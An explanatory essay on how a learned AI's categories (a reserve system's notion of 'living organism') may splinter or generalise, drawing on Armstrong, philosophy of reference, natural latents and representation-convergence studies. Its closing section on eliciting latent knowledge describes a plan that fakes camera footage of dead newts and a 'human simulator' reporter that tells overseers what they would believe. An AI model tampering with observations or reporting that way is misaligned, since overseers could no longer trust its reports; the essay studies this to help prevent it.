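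Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, tested the restriction with the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of payments that grows almost every day. The past behaviour of someone who has always wanted a high bank balance also fits a wish for a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Armstrong replied that splintering in this loose sense happens constantly, but that one should ignore a sudden reversal unless something in the person's conduct points to it. A rule with a reversal is more complicated, people's other values don't reverse like this, and most people would say they don't want theirs to. These are good reasons to assume that the managers' concern for deer won't reverse next March, but the last two depend on knowledge of human beings, which the formalism does not supply.

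### One pond, two counts

Every deer, newt, oak and fern in the reserve's training pictures had cells and belonged to a kind that copies itself. The boulders, fence posts and trucks had neither property. Once the system has the station's microscopes, its new model includes the features "has cells" and "copies itself, with or without a host". Suppose, for simplicity, that the managers want as many living organisms as possible in a pond. The system could count things with cells or things that copy themselves. Both rules are simple, and both reproduce every training label.

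Suppose a pond contains 100 bacteria and 10,000 viruses that infect bacteria. It has 100 living organisms if the term means things made of cells, and 10,100 if it means things that replicate.

Suppose that each infection uses up one virus and bursts one bacterium, releasing 50 new viruses, and that nothing else changes during the day. The system can filter out the viruses, leave the pond alone and let 20 bacteria become infected, or stir the water until every bacterium is infected.

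| Action | Bacteria at the end | Viruses at the end | Count by cells | Count by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out the viruses | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Leave the pond alone | 80 | 10,980 | 80 | 11,060 |
| Stir the water | 0 | 14,900 | 0 | 14,900 |

The two counts rank the actions in opposite orders. A system that maximises cells filters the pond, and one that maximises copying kills every bacterium in it. If the copying system planned further ahead, it would feed the bacteria first to have more of them to infect. Averaging the two counts equally isn't much of a compromise, because the viruses are so numerous that stirring still scores highest, at 7,450.

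The order in which the system learns things can hide the split. Suppose its model includes cells from early on but not copying. When it first examines the pond, counting things with cells is the only natural way to extend its reward. By the time it learns about copying, its reward already applies to ponds full of viruses, so it goes on counting cells. The reward doesn't splinter at either step. But if the system compares its latest model directly with the training pictures, it finds both successors. Armstrong concludes that a system should always check for splintering by comparing its model with the original training environment, not with its previous model. This is especially important if splintering is the system's signal to ask its managers or act cautiously.

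Even unlabeled observations affect which successors a system has to consider. Armstrong gave a simple example on the podcast AXRP. Each training image shows one digit above another, and the two are always the same, either zeros or ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but any curve of either digit would distinguish the images equally well. If the system then sees images with a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If it sees digits with mismatched left and right halves, other features matter. In the reserve, the system can learn that copying and having cells are separate features by observing viruses, which get copied but have no cells, and a sterile mule, which has cells but can't reproduce. Armstrong thinks getting the right successor onto the list of candidates is often harder than choosing it from the list.

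Human categories split in the same way. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Extrapolation* that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features. The features of death occurred together until medical advances separated them. A police system that still defined death by a stopped heart would arrest transplant surgeons.

An old category may have one successor, several or none. Armstrong told AXRP that energy before and after relativity is recognisably one concept. "Temperature" has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and the feeling of warmth or cold. Armstrong thinks the ancient theory that everything consists of earth, air, fire and water has no real successor, though its prediction that a stone thrown into a pond will sink still holds. Filan pointed out that people still talk about air and fire, and mostly agree about which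 is which. That agreement might not extend to the atmosphere of another planet.

### New cases and new features

One reader thought Armstrong had treated two different events as one, and gave the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs by colour because its training pictures show only black cats and white dogs. A picture of a white cat would be out of distribution, but the classifier would still describe pictures in the same terms as before. The reader proposed reserving "splintering" for changes that a learning system makes to itself, or at least recognising that splintering has two causes.

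Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since a remedy for one might work for the other. The reader answered that it matters for prevention. Keeping a classifier from encountering white cats means controlling its surroundings or giving it a way to detect unfamiliar pictures, while keeping a system from revising its features dangerously means changing how it learns. The reader agreed that the remedies might be much the same once the damage was done. Armstrong was mainly interested in those remedies, especially ones a system could apply by itself.

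Both positions are reasonable, and the formalism can represent both events. A refinement can add environments while the features stay the same, as with the white cat, or add features, as with the microscopes. The reader's distinction is more useful for the reserve's managers, because a fence can keep mechanical newts off the site but can't stop the system from discovering viruses in its own pond water.

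The framework may also be too flexible to explain much. Armstrong has connected splintering to nearly every problem in AI safety, including reward tampering and unwanted side effects, and warned that an idea meant to solve every problem solves none. Armstrong told AXRP that it is easy to construct toy examples in which extending a concept succeeds or fails, and that the formalism may be too general and may turn out to be useful only as a tool for thinking.

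The formalism doesn't predict which categories will splinter, because that depends on what counts as simple, but it does distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In the first, the managers have a definite preference that the training examples didn't capture, and more examples would convey it. In the second, the managers' preferences are themselves undetermined, and Armstrong notes that asking for more feedback is then not enough. For example, a manager shown the pond might say at once that nobody wants a tank of viruses, but have no opinion about a self-copying program.

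### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Arbital uses two examples to show that choosing a successor can decide a question of value. The diamond maximiser counts carbon atoms and at first knows nothing of their parts. When it learns about atomic nuclei, it finds that most carbon atoms have six protons and six neutrons, but some, called carbon-14, have two extra neutrons. Carbon-14 is heavier but forms the same chemical bonds. It counts as carbon if the system redefines carbon as any nucleus with six protons, but not if the new definition also requires six neutrons. The system's old goal fits both definitions, and no further measurement of carbon-14 would show which one to use.

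The right definition for the maximiser depends on what it wanted diamonds for. Carbon-14's extra neutrons are irrelevant if the maximiser cares about chemical structure, but they matter if it wants diamonds that last, because carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen.

The category "person" raises the same problem with much more at stake. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they can describe a chimpanzee as having some of them, such as a smaller frontal cortex and the ability to plan and empathise, but not language with the recursive structure of human speech. Even if nobody disputes these facts, anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities still has to choose how large a cortex and which abilities to require. That choice determines whether chimpanzees receive the concern owed to persons. It might look like a technical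 step in updating a model, and an engineer could take it without realising that it was a moral choice.

Some moral categories have escaped this difficulty because they have few borderline cases. Armstrong said on AXRP that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because humans are clearly distinct from other animals, and that the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the line is less clear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, the concept of human rights would be harder to apply. One response is to avoid creating borderline beings, but that wouldn't help with the reserve, where the pond already contains viruses.

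Arbital suggests separating a more formal problem from the moral one. The formal problem is how a system should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only kind, or how it could at least keep counting carbon-12 as carbon while it identified the doubtful cases and asked about them. In the reserve, this means making sure that a deer still counts as living once the model describes it as a mass of cells. A method could do that and leave people to decide whether a virus counts as living.

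### What the old word applied to

When a theory changes, philosophers of language ask what the old words referred to all along. If "living organism" already had a definite extension (the set of things it applies to) when the managers gave their instruction, designers could use it to choose between successors without making a new value judgment. Philosophers have proposed several ways to find such an extension, and viruses are a hard test for each of them.

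#### Follow the nature of the samples

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word for a natural kind, such as "water" or "gold", applies to whatever shares the underlying nature of the things people use it for. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is like ours except that its rivers and lakes hold XYZ, a different liquid that is indistinguishable from water in ordinary conditions. In 1750, before modern chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Putnam holds that they were nevertheless talking about different liquids, because each word applied to whatever was the same liquid as the local samples. When chemists later discovered that water is H₂O, the extension of "water" stayed the same and people learned what it had been.

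The labelled deer and oaks could serve as samples in the same way. Whether viruses count as living would then depend on whether they share the underlying properties that deer and oaks have in common, even though the managers didn't know what those properties were when they chose the pictures. This would be attractive because better science would bring the system closer to what the managers meant.

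The deer, newts, oaks and ferns in the training pictures share several properties, and the pictures don't show which one defines the category. They are all made of cells with a nucleus, which would exclude bacteria. They are all made of cells of some kind, which would include bacteria but exclude viruses. They all carry genes, as viruses do. They all belong to lineages that evolve, as some self-copying programs might.

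Putnam acknowledges this difficulty in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He counts two liquids as the same if they agree in their important physical properties, and he calls importance "an interest-relative notion". What a thing is made of usually matters most. But someone who uses XYZ as water may call it water, and whether silicon-based creatures on Mars that look just like tigers are tigers depends on the context. To apply this to viruses, one would have to know which shared property matters to the managers, which is what they were trying to find out.

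Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, also describes natural kinds as classes whose usual characteristics are held together by deep-lying mechanisms. This narrows the choice of successor a little. The workings of a cell explain why a bacterium feeds, grows and divides, whereas a virus is copied by a host cell's machinery. Someone explaining growth would therefore draw the line at cells, while someone forecasting an epidemic would group viruses with bacteria because both spread and mutate.

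Critics complain that this approach makes reference too easy, because pointing at samples seems to succeed even when nothing unites them. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* combines samples with descriptions. Hao argues that a description of what a thing causes can remain exactly true through a change of theory if it includes the experimental conditions in which scientists used it. These conditions resemble the set $E$ in Armstrong's models and have the same limitation, in that a description tied to the conditions of the training pictures will remain true of deer but won't extend to viruses.

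#### Defer to experts

Putnam admits in *Meaning and Reference* that he cannot tell an elm from a beech. When he says "elm", the word still applies only to elms, because he relies on other speakers who can tell the difference. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. The managers rely on the station's biologists in the same way if they ask whether a grey crust on a boulder is a lichen or a mineral stain. The biologists know how to find out, and the managers should accept their answer.

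Biologists already have the relevant facts about viruses and still disagree about whether to call them alive. If they settle on an answer, it may be a decision rather than a discovery. LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* argues that "whales are mammals, not fish" was vague as earlier speakers used it, and that scientists made it true by refining the terms rather than finding that it had been true all along. Metapsychology's review of the book gives the example of monotremes, egg-laying animals such as the platypus, whose discovery exposed an unsuspected vagueness in "mammal". Jade turned out to consist of two different minerals, and the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes experts as having simply decided that it is two natural kinds rather than one.

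If LaPorte is right, managers who defer to experts are relying on people who are answering a different question. A virologist might count viruses as alive because it makes the history of evolution easier to describe. That could be an excellent reason to use the wider category in a textbook, but it doesn't help the managers decide whether to vaccinate the deer.

#### Ask what speakers would accept on reflection

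Suppose Archimedes had a piece of metal that passed every test for gold available in ancient Greece but was something else. Putnam argues in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* that we could have changed Archimedes' mind. We might have shown him that the metal separated into two when melted, or that it behaved differently from other pieces he called gold in some other experiment. He would have concluded that it might not be gold, and would have agreed with us after hearing the full explanation. On this view, the right successor to an old category is the one its original users would accept once they understood the new facts.

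This has a clear advantage for the managers, because someone could show them the pond figures and ask what they want the system to do. Many would probably say that they don't care whether a virus is alive and never meant to protect one.

The method is less reliable where people have no settled view. Putnam considers the possibility that Archimedes would have insisted that anything with the familiar properties was gold, and admits that we can't be certain how ancient Greek words worked. A manager might be equally stubborn about viruses, and two managers might reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. The way the facts are presented can also matter. Armstrong told AXRP that a suitably told story can make almost any behaviour look fair or unfair.

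It is also unclear how much reflection to allow. Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extension is from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Many of the statement's original supporters would have rejected that conclusion, at least at first, although their successors reached it by steps one can follow. If the managers' view of viruses would also change over several generations of argument, either their present view or their descendants' view could count as what they would accept on reflection.

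#### Accept that the old term was indeterminate

The philosopher Hartry Field, in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), considered what Newton's followers meant by "mass". In relativity, two quantities can claim the name. Proper mass, $m$, is the same however fast an object moves, while relativistic mass grows with its speed $v$:

$$m_{\text{rel}}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},$$

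where $c$ is the speed of light. For a cart, the two are the same to far more decimal places than anyone in Newton's day could have measured. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25 per cent greater. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that there is no fact about which of the two the Newtonians referred to, and that their word partially referred to both.

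We can then call an old statement true if it holds for both quantities, false if it fails for both, and undetermined if they disagree. We can treat the reserve example the same way. "The deer is a living organism" is true whether "living organism" refers to things with cells or to things that copy themselves, and "The boulder is a living organism" is false either way. "The virus is a living organism" was neither true nor false when the managers gave their instruction, because the two meanings disagree about viruses.

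Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, took a more radical view of the same episode. *Meaning spaces* discusses his claim that the laws derived from Einstein's theory for slow-moving objects are not really Newton's laws, because terms such as "mass" no longer refer to the same things. Applied to the reserve, this would mean that the managers' instruction lost its subject when the system learned microbiology, which is hard to believe because the deer are still there. If Papineau (1996) errs, it is in the other direction. *Theory-Dependent Terms* argues that theoretical definitions are imprecise but that this does not normally make reference indeterminate. For example, the managers may never have settled whether growth is part of what "living" means, but this makes no difference to how they sort deer and boulders.

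Papineau's "normally" leaves room for viruses to be an exception, and Field's account fits them better than its rivals do because it doesn't force an answer where the samples, experts and speakers leave the question open. Its weakness is that the system still has to decide whether to run the pump at the pond, whereas a historian of physics can leave one of Newton's statements undetermined.

### Separating what is alive from what is protected

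Much of the difficulty with "living organism" comes from using one category both to make predictions and to state the goal. The managers could use a separate category for each. The system would keep $L(x)$ for predictions, and its goal would be defined with a different function, $P(x)$, which is 1 if the managers want $x$ protected and 0 if they don't.

$L$ could then widen as far as the evidence warranted. Suppose the system comes to count bacteria as alive, but $P$ is 0 for them. It can disinfect a trough without registering harm. Because it understands what soil bacteria do, it can also predict that sterilising the soil would kill the oaks, so it will leave the hillside alone to protect them. Biologists could decide on scientific grounds whether viruses are alive, and their decision wouldn't change whether a pump runs.

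Armstrong similarly says on the AXRP podcast that a system needs to extend only the concepts that people's values depend on. Few people care about the blockchain for its own sake, so a system can treat it as a matter of fact and concentrate on what people want their money for.

The separation moves the difficulty to $P$. If the managers define $P$ by reference to $L$, for instance as "living things that can feel pain", widening $L$ can also widen $P$. If the system learns $P$ from labelled examples, $P$ is also a learned category, and its possible successors can classify new cases differently. Pictures of protected deer and oaks fit both "things with cells" and "things large enough for a visitor to see". In a neural network, $L$ and $P$ may also use the same internal features, so that further training in microbiology changes both, even though the engineers wrote them as two functions.

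Some words don't divide neatly into a fact and a value. Armstrong's example is "clickbait", which means material that attracts people's attention when giving it isn't good for them. A programmer who treats every numbered list as a sign of clickbait has made a value judgement, perhaps without noticing. "Pest" works the same way in the reserve, because without the judgement that the animals do unwelcome damage, there is no biological category for the system to learn. "Harm", which the formula leaves to $h(x)$, may be another.

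The managers also would not always want $P$ to stay fixed while $L$ changed. Suppose they left snails unprotected because they assumed that snails feel nothing, and the station then finds good evidence that snails suffer. Most of the managers would want that finding to change what the system protects, but they would not want a finding that viruses evolve to do the same. To treat the two findings differently, the system needs some account of why the deer were worth protecting, and the training pictures recorded only that they were.

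## Whether different learners arrive at the same categories

The managers would have less to explain if the system already divided the world into the categories they use. Many researchers hope good learners will end up with much the same categories, because some groupings help anyone who tries to predict the world.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an online essay, supports this hope with an argument about how people learn words. A one-megabyte image file contains eight million bits, so there are $2^{2^{8{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort such files into pictures of dogs and other pictures. No realistic number of labelled examples could identify the right way. Yet people usually understand what someone means by "dog" after one to five examples. They must have already grouped dogs together from looking at the world, and needed the examples only to learn which group the word names. Different people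 arrive at the same group even though they have seen different dogs.

But people have similar brains and senses, so agreement among them is limited evidence about other kinds of learner. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in a 1975 paper that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions while describing the world in very different terms. Suppose one system counts bacteria to forecast when a trough will foul, and another tracks chemicals in the water. If their forecasts always match, checking the forecasts can't show whether either system represents bacteria at all.

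### When one learner's concept carries over to another

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that what people value depends on hidden variables in their own model of the world, not on the exact state of every particle. The managers therefore need to know whether the system's model contains the same variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one learner can be certain that another learner's model contains the first learner's concept.

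Their theorem concerns two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two learners who assign the same probability to every combination of them. Each learner explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable, called a latent. The managers' latent is $\Lambda_M$ and the system's is $\Lambda_S$. Each latent must account for the whole connection, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the latent, meaning that once a learner knows the latent's value, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.

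Under these conditions, the managers can be certain that $\Lambda_M$ is a function of the system's latent $\Lambda_S$, whatever that latent is, if and only if $\Lambda_M$ can also be recovered from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. It contains exactly the information that the two observations share.

Their main example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed motions of the molecules in two widely separated regions. Each region contains so many molecules that a physicist could work out the temperature very precisely from either region alone. Once the physicist knows the temperature, the motions in one region give almost no further information about those in the other. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent. A second physicist might never use the word "temperature", but any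 variable that fully explains the connection between the regions will contain the information needed to calculate the temperature.

Suppose the managers can recover their latent from either observation, so that $\Lambda_M=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$. Given any fixed value of the system's latent $\Lambda_S$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. If each takes some value with probability $p$, the first takes it while the second does not with probability $p(1-p)$. Since the two are always equal, this probability must be zero, so $p$ is 0 or 1. Each value of $\Lambda_S$ therefore goes with only one value of $\Lambda_M$, which makes $\Lambda_M$ a function of $\Lambda_S$.

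For the converse, the guarantee has to hold for every latent the system might use, including a copy of $X_1$. This copy is a valid latent because once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ gives no further information about it. The managers must therefore be able to calculate $\Lambda_M$ from $X_1$ alone. The system might instead copy $X_2$, so they must also be able to calculate $\Lambda_M$ from $X_2$ alone.

Real categories rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure uncertainty by entropy, $H$, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The errors then add up:

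$$H(\Lambda_M\mid\Lambda_S)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2.$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the uncertainty about $\Lambda_M$ that remains after seeing only $X_1$ or only $X_2$, and $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measures how far the observations are from being independent given the system's latent.

In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The first batch determines this majority exactly. Given only the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first batch's majority is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins very close to fair. The flips are independent given the bias, so the other errors are zero. Someone who knows only the bias can therefore predict the majority with an average uncertainty of at most 0.058 bits.

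### Why deer are easier than life

Suppose a ranger collects hair and blood from one deer. If the laboratory tests only for genetic markers typical of each species, either sample is enough to identify the animal as a deer, and the samples have little else in common. Species is then close to a natural latent. If the laboratory sequences both genomes in full, the samples also share this deer's own mutations, so knowing the species no longer makes them independent.

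Species doesn't have to explain everything that the samples share, though, because the first half of the proof used only the fact that $\Lambda_M$ can be recovered from each observation. If a system explains the match between the samples by the deer's individual genome, its latent still determines the species, even if the system never uses the managers' category "deer".

The boundary between living and non-living things is a harder case. Suppose a collection holds 100 things, of which 50 are animals or plants and 50 are stones. Let $X_1$ record whether a thing has cells, and $X_2$ whether it copies itself, with or without a host. Either observation is enough to tell whether a thing is a stone, so "living" is an exact natural latent.

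Adding one virus, which copies itself but has no cells, brings the collection to 101 things. If "living" means having cells, observing only whether a thing copies itself leaves an average uncertainty of 0.07 bits about whether it is living. The uncertainty is the same if "living" means copying itself and only the presence of cells is observed. Both versions are therefore approximate natural latents with the same small error, and they disagree only about the virus. The theorem's conditions don't favor either version, and a system could satisfy them while tracking only copying.

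With 100 viruses in the collection instead of one, the error rises to 0.69 bits. The total uncertainty about whether a thing is living is then only 0.81 bits, so the theorem guarantees very little.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* also applies the idea to the general properties of a category. A single dog may have three legs, but any thousand dogs picked at random will show what dogs are usually like, so the essay compares large random groups instead of individuals. The groups have to be mixed, because closely related dogs resemble each other in ways that dogs in general do not. This works less well for life as a whole. All known organisms are related, so comparing groups of them can't fully separate what life requires from what they all happened to inherit.

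One reader of the essay objects that the method is circular, because collecting a thousand dogs requires knowing what a dog is. The reply compares the method to a standard clustering algorithm, which starts from a rough grouping, calculates the typical properties of each group, moves each thing to the group it fits best, and repeats until nothing changes. This usually leaves only a few stable answers, much as two equations can determine two unknowns even when each is defined in terms of the other.

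The reader also asks who chose the properties to compare. According to the essay, the choice hardly matters for a good category. Sorting by genome, fur or bark, for example, produces the same group of dogs. The choice does matter for viruses, because sorting by genes puts them with bacteria, while sorting by metabolism leaves them out. Several stable answers are much better than $2^{2^{8{,}000{,}000}}$ possible ones, but the managers would still have to choose among them.

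### When one learner's predictions move ahead

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both learners make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. The learners may disagree about other things, so the managers' concept of a deer can carry over to a system that knows far more about soil than they do. But if the system expects the green film on the pond to divide by morning and the managers expect it to stay as it is, the theorem gives no guarantee about concepts that explain the film.

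An approximate match between the two learners' predictions is also not always enough for the theorem to apply, according to the authors' replies on the LessWrong page for *Natural Latents*. They say that another version, based on Solomonoff induction (an idealised method that favours hypotheses with short computer programs), avoids this problem.

One reader says that, under a more tolerant version of the theorem, even a superintelligent system would need latents that map approximately onto ours for any part of the world that it predicts only slightly better than we do. The authors agree, provided that the theorem can be extended. It would still give no such assurance for parts of the world that the system predicts much better, and these are probably the parts where it has learned about new kinds of thing and its categories have widened.

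Another reader suggests that the managers and the system start by settling on the same probabilities for some future observations, while their predictions still agree. The system would then make the observations, and the managers would calculate the variable they care about from the system's latents. According to the paper, this kind of updating is likely to cause the mismatch that the theorem can't always tolerate. The reader also concedes that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't reveal reliably. In the reserve, a deer's pain might be one of them.

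The theorem doesn't supply a translation, even where one exists. In their replies, the authors also warn that anyone trying to apply these results directly to language models is probably confused. Whether actual networks share categories is an empirical question.

### Whether neural networks converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. It argues that pictures and sentences are different views of the same world, and that as networks learn more tasks, fewer ways of representing the world suit all of those tasks. It reports that better language models are more like vision models in which things they represent as similar.

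One measure of agreement between a vision model and a language model uses 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, researchers find the ten others the vision model represents as most similar to it, and the ten captions the language model represents as most similar to its caption. The score is the average share of those ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten captions. It is 1 if the two models always agree and about 0.01 if they agree only by chance.

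Such scores are hard to interpret. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Larger networks represent each item with more numbers, which can raise some similarity scores even between unrelated data. They also have more layers, which gives more chances of a high score because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings of pictures and captions and measured how much similarity remained.

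Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure of overall similarity correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how close they place them.

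Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even this more limited agreement. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two models may choose the same nearest neighbour only because nothing more similar is available. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool to 15 million, the agreement score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger pool, the vision model might choose a car in the same pose, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged pools.

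When the researchers compared the nearest 1 per cent of the pool instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. On a separate set of pictures sorted into named classes, they agreed fairly well about which classes resemble each other (a correlation of 0.79, against at least 0.94 between vision models), but much less about the full ranking of individual pictures by similarity. Lengthening captions beyond 100 to 250 words did little to close the gap. Six language models, by contrast, agreed closely about fine differences within each class, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

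In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies reach different conclusions partly because they test for different kinds of agreement. Two networks can rank every item's neighbours in the same order but place those neighbours at different distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly notes that Gröger and colleagues' local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

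Shi and colleagues also find limits in the two rebuttals. When they corrected scores at a fixed layer instead of the best match over all layers, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model. The ten nearest items among 15 million are also much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024, so the larger pool is at least partly a stricter test. They conclude that convergence in overall structure remains an open question.

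Even strong agreement between networks would not show that they had found categories that exist in the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights had more similar representations than trained ones, so much of the measured similarity must come from the models' shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since networks may also share accidental correlations.

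The best-supported finding is that different learners agree on broad categories. A vision system and a language model would probably both separate deer from trucks. They might still differ on whether a virus is closer to a bacterium or a grain of dust, especially if one learned about viruses from microscope images and the other from textbooks.

### Language models' categories and people's

The managers need the system's categories to match their own, not just those of other networks. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the categories of more than 40 language models with people's. It used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, furniture and clothing, from three psychology studies of the 1970s. An algorithm grouped the items by how each model represents them, and the researchers scored how well these groups matched the human categories, with about 0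 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

Every model did better than chance, and the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. Larger models didn't always score higher. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

The models matched people less well on typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. Shani and colleagues compared people's typicality ratings with the similarity between a model's representations of an item and of its category's name. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated the categories best tended to preserve typicality worst.

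These results concern the models' internal representations, and a model might order birds by typicality quite well if asked. The study also left out closed models such as GPT-5 because it required access to internal representations. It therefore doesn't show that today's best models misjudge which birds are typical. But an engineer who used distance from the word "organism" inside one of the studied models to measure how clearly something is an organism would often get an order that people would reject.

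*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested whether language models' predictions in Italian reflect which examples of a category people find typical. It compared the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences, one naming the example that came to people most readily and the other naming the one that came least readily. The models predicted the more typical example more reliably when the difference between the two was large for people.

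A model can contain a distinction without organising its categories around it. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) trained a simple classifier to recognise names, dates, numbers and similar phrases in the representations of two early language models, ELMo and BERT. They gave it no labels for the different types, but let it form up to 32 groups. The groups clearly separated people from everything else with ELMo, but combined them with countries and nationalities with BERT. In both models, small numbers, up to about seven, were grouped with words such as "third" and apart from larger numbers, a division that few people would think to make.

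The main divisions in BERT's representations grouped people with places and did not separate out "person" as its own category. BERT had still learned what a person is, since a classifier could sort its representations into the standard types with good accuracy when the researchers supplied the labels.

There is less evidence about living things in particular. The test by He and colleagues for animal nouns in Pythia's weights shows that a model distinguishes "newt" from "hammer", but not where it would place a virus or a self-copying program. Experiments with everyday categories show little about where a learner would draw the boundary of "living organism" across everything the reserve's system might encounter.

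### Whether language models already have the concept

Someone could reply that the managers no longer need to teach the category. A current language model has learned from people's writing to classify deer and ferns as alive, to describe biologists' disagreement about viruses, and to infer that people who ask it to protect living organisms probably don't mean the bacteria in a trough. The managers could build the reserve's system around such a model and discard their several thousand pictures.

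This objection is largely right about what language models know, and natural latents help to explain why. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* discusses laws, which people invent and can change. Because most police officers and courts apply the same laws, one could learn the laws by studying almost any large group of officers and courts. An outside observer would have to represent the laws to explain what these groups have in common, even if it did not care about the laws. People's use of "living organism" is similar. Most speakers apply the term to deer but not to boulders, so learning this pattern helps a model predict what people write.

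A system can also learn how people disagree. One ranger's opinion about viruses doesn't reveal another's, but two large groups of rangers will probably divide in similar proportions. The system could therefore know quite precisely that, say, 40 per cent of people call viruses alive. That figure would accurately describe how people use the word, but the system would still have to decide whether to vaccinate the deer.

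The objection removes much of the difficulty for common cases. A language model would have no trouble classifying the lichens that the managers forgot to photograph. Rare cases are harder, partly because people have written less about them. There may be no settled usage to learn for something half tissue and half circuitry, in which case the model would have to extend the category itself.

Ordinary testing is also unlikely to reveal how it would do so. If one decision in 10,000 involves a doubtful case, a random sample of 1,000 decisions has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The managers would have to construct doubtful cases themselves, and they can only construct the ones they think of.

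A system can also know how people use a term without acting on that knowledge. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters represented their inputs similarly but disagreed in their reasoning. Their representations were most alike on hard problems, where the reasoning tended to fail. Two systems with similar representations of a pond may therefore still use them differently.

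In the reserve, engineers might connect a language model to the pumps and train the combined system on decisions that rangers approved. Goal misgeneralisation could make the pump controls depend on whether an animal is large enough for a ranger to notice, even if the model's concept of "living organism" stays intact. The system would correctly describe newt eggs as living organisms and still pump them out with the pond water, so asking it whether the eggs are alive would not show the managers which category the pumps depend on. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* raises a similar concern that even if "good" is a natural category, so is "seems good but is actually bad", and someone who wants the first has to separate it from the second inside the model.

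## Finding the human category inside a learned model

If the system's world model already represents whether a newt is alive, the managers could try to read the answer from the model instead of inferring it from what the pumps do. They would first have to find the part of the model that corresponds to their own category, a problem called ontology identification. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, treat it as part of the larger problem of training a system to report facts that its model contains but its cameras don't show.

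### A predictor and a reporter

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a computer-controlled vault that guards a diamond. A trained network, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The vault then carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to its owners. However, a plan can look good because it tampers with the camera's view, for instance by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

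The reserve could have the same problem. Suppose the managers approve the system's plans for its pumps after watching predicted footage of a pond. One plan would kill the newts by fouling the water but leave the current running, so their bodies would drift as if swimming. To predict that footage correctly, the model probably has to represent in some form that the newts are dead and the current is moving them, but the managers would see only that the newts are moving.

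Christiano and colleagues add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is this organism alive?" Rangers in the reserve could train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers correctly when the footage would fool them.

To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both people and the predictor reason with Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables linked by arrows that show what depends on what. A ranger's network might include "the newt is alive" and "the newt is moving". The predictor's might include oxygen levels and the chemical state of thousands of small regions of tissue. At least two reporters could then fit the rangers' answers:

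- The **direct translator** calculates "the newt is alive" from the predictor's own variables, such as those for the newt's heart and muscles.
- The **human simulator** takes only the footage and the planned actions from the predictor, and calculates what a ranger who saw them would believe.

| Case | The newt | A ranger's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
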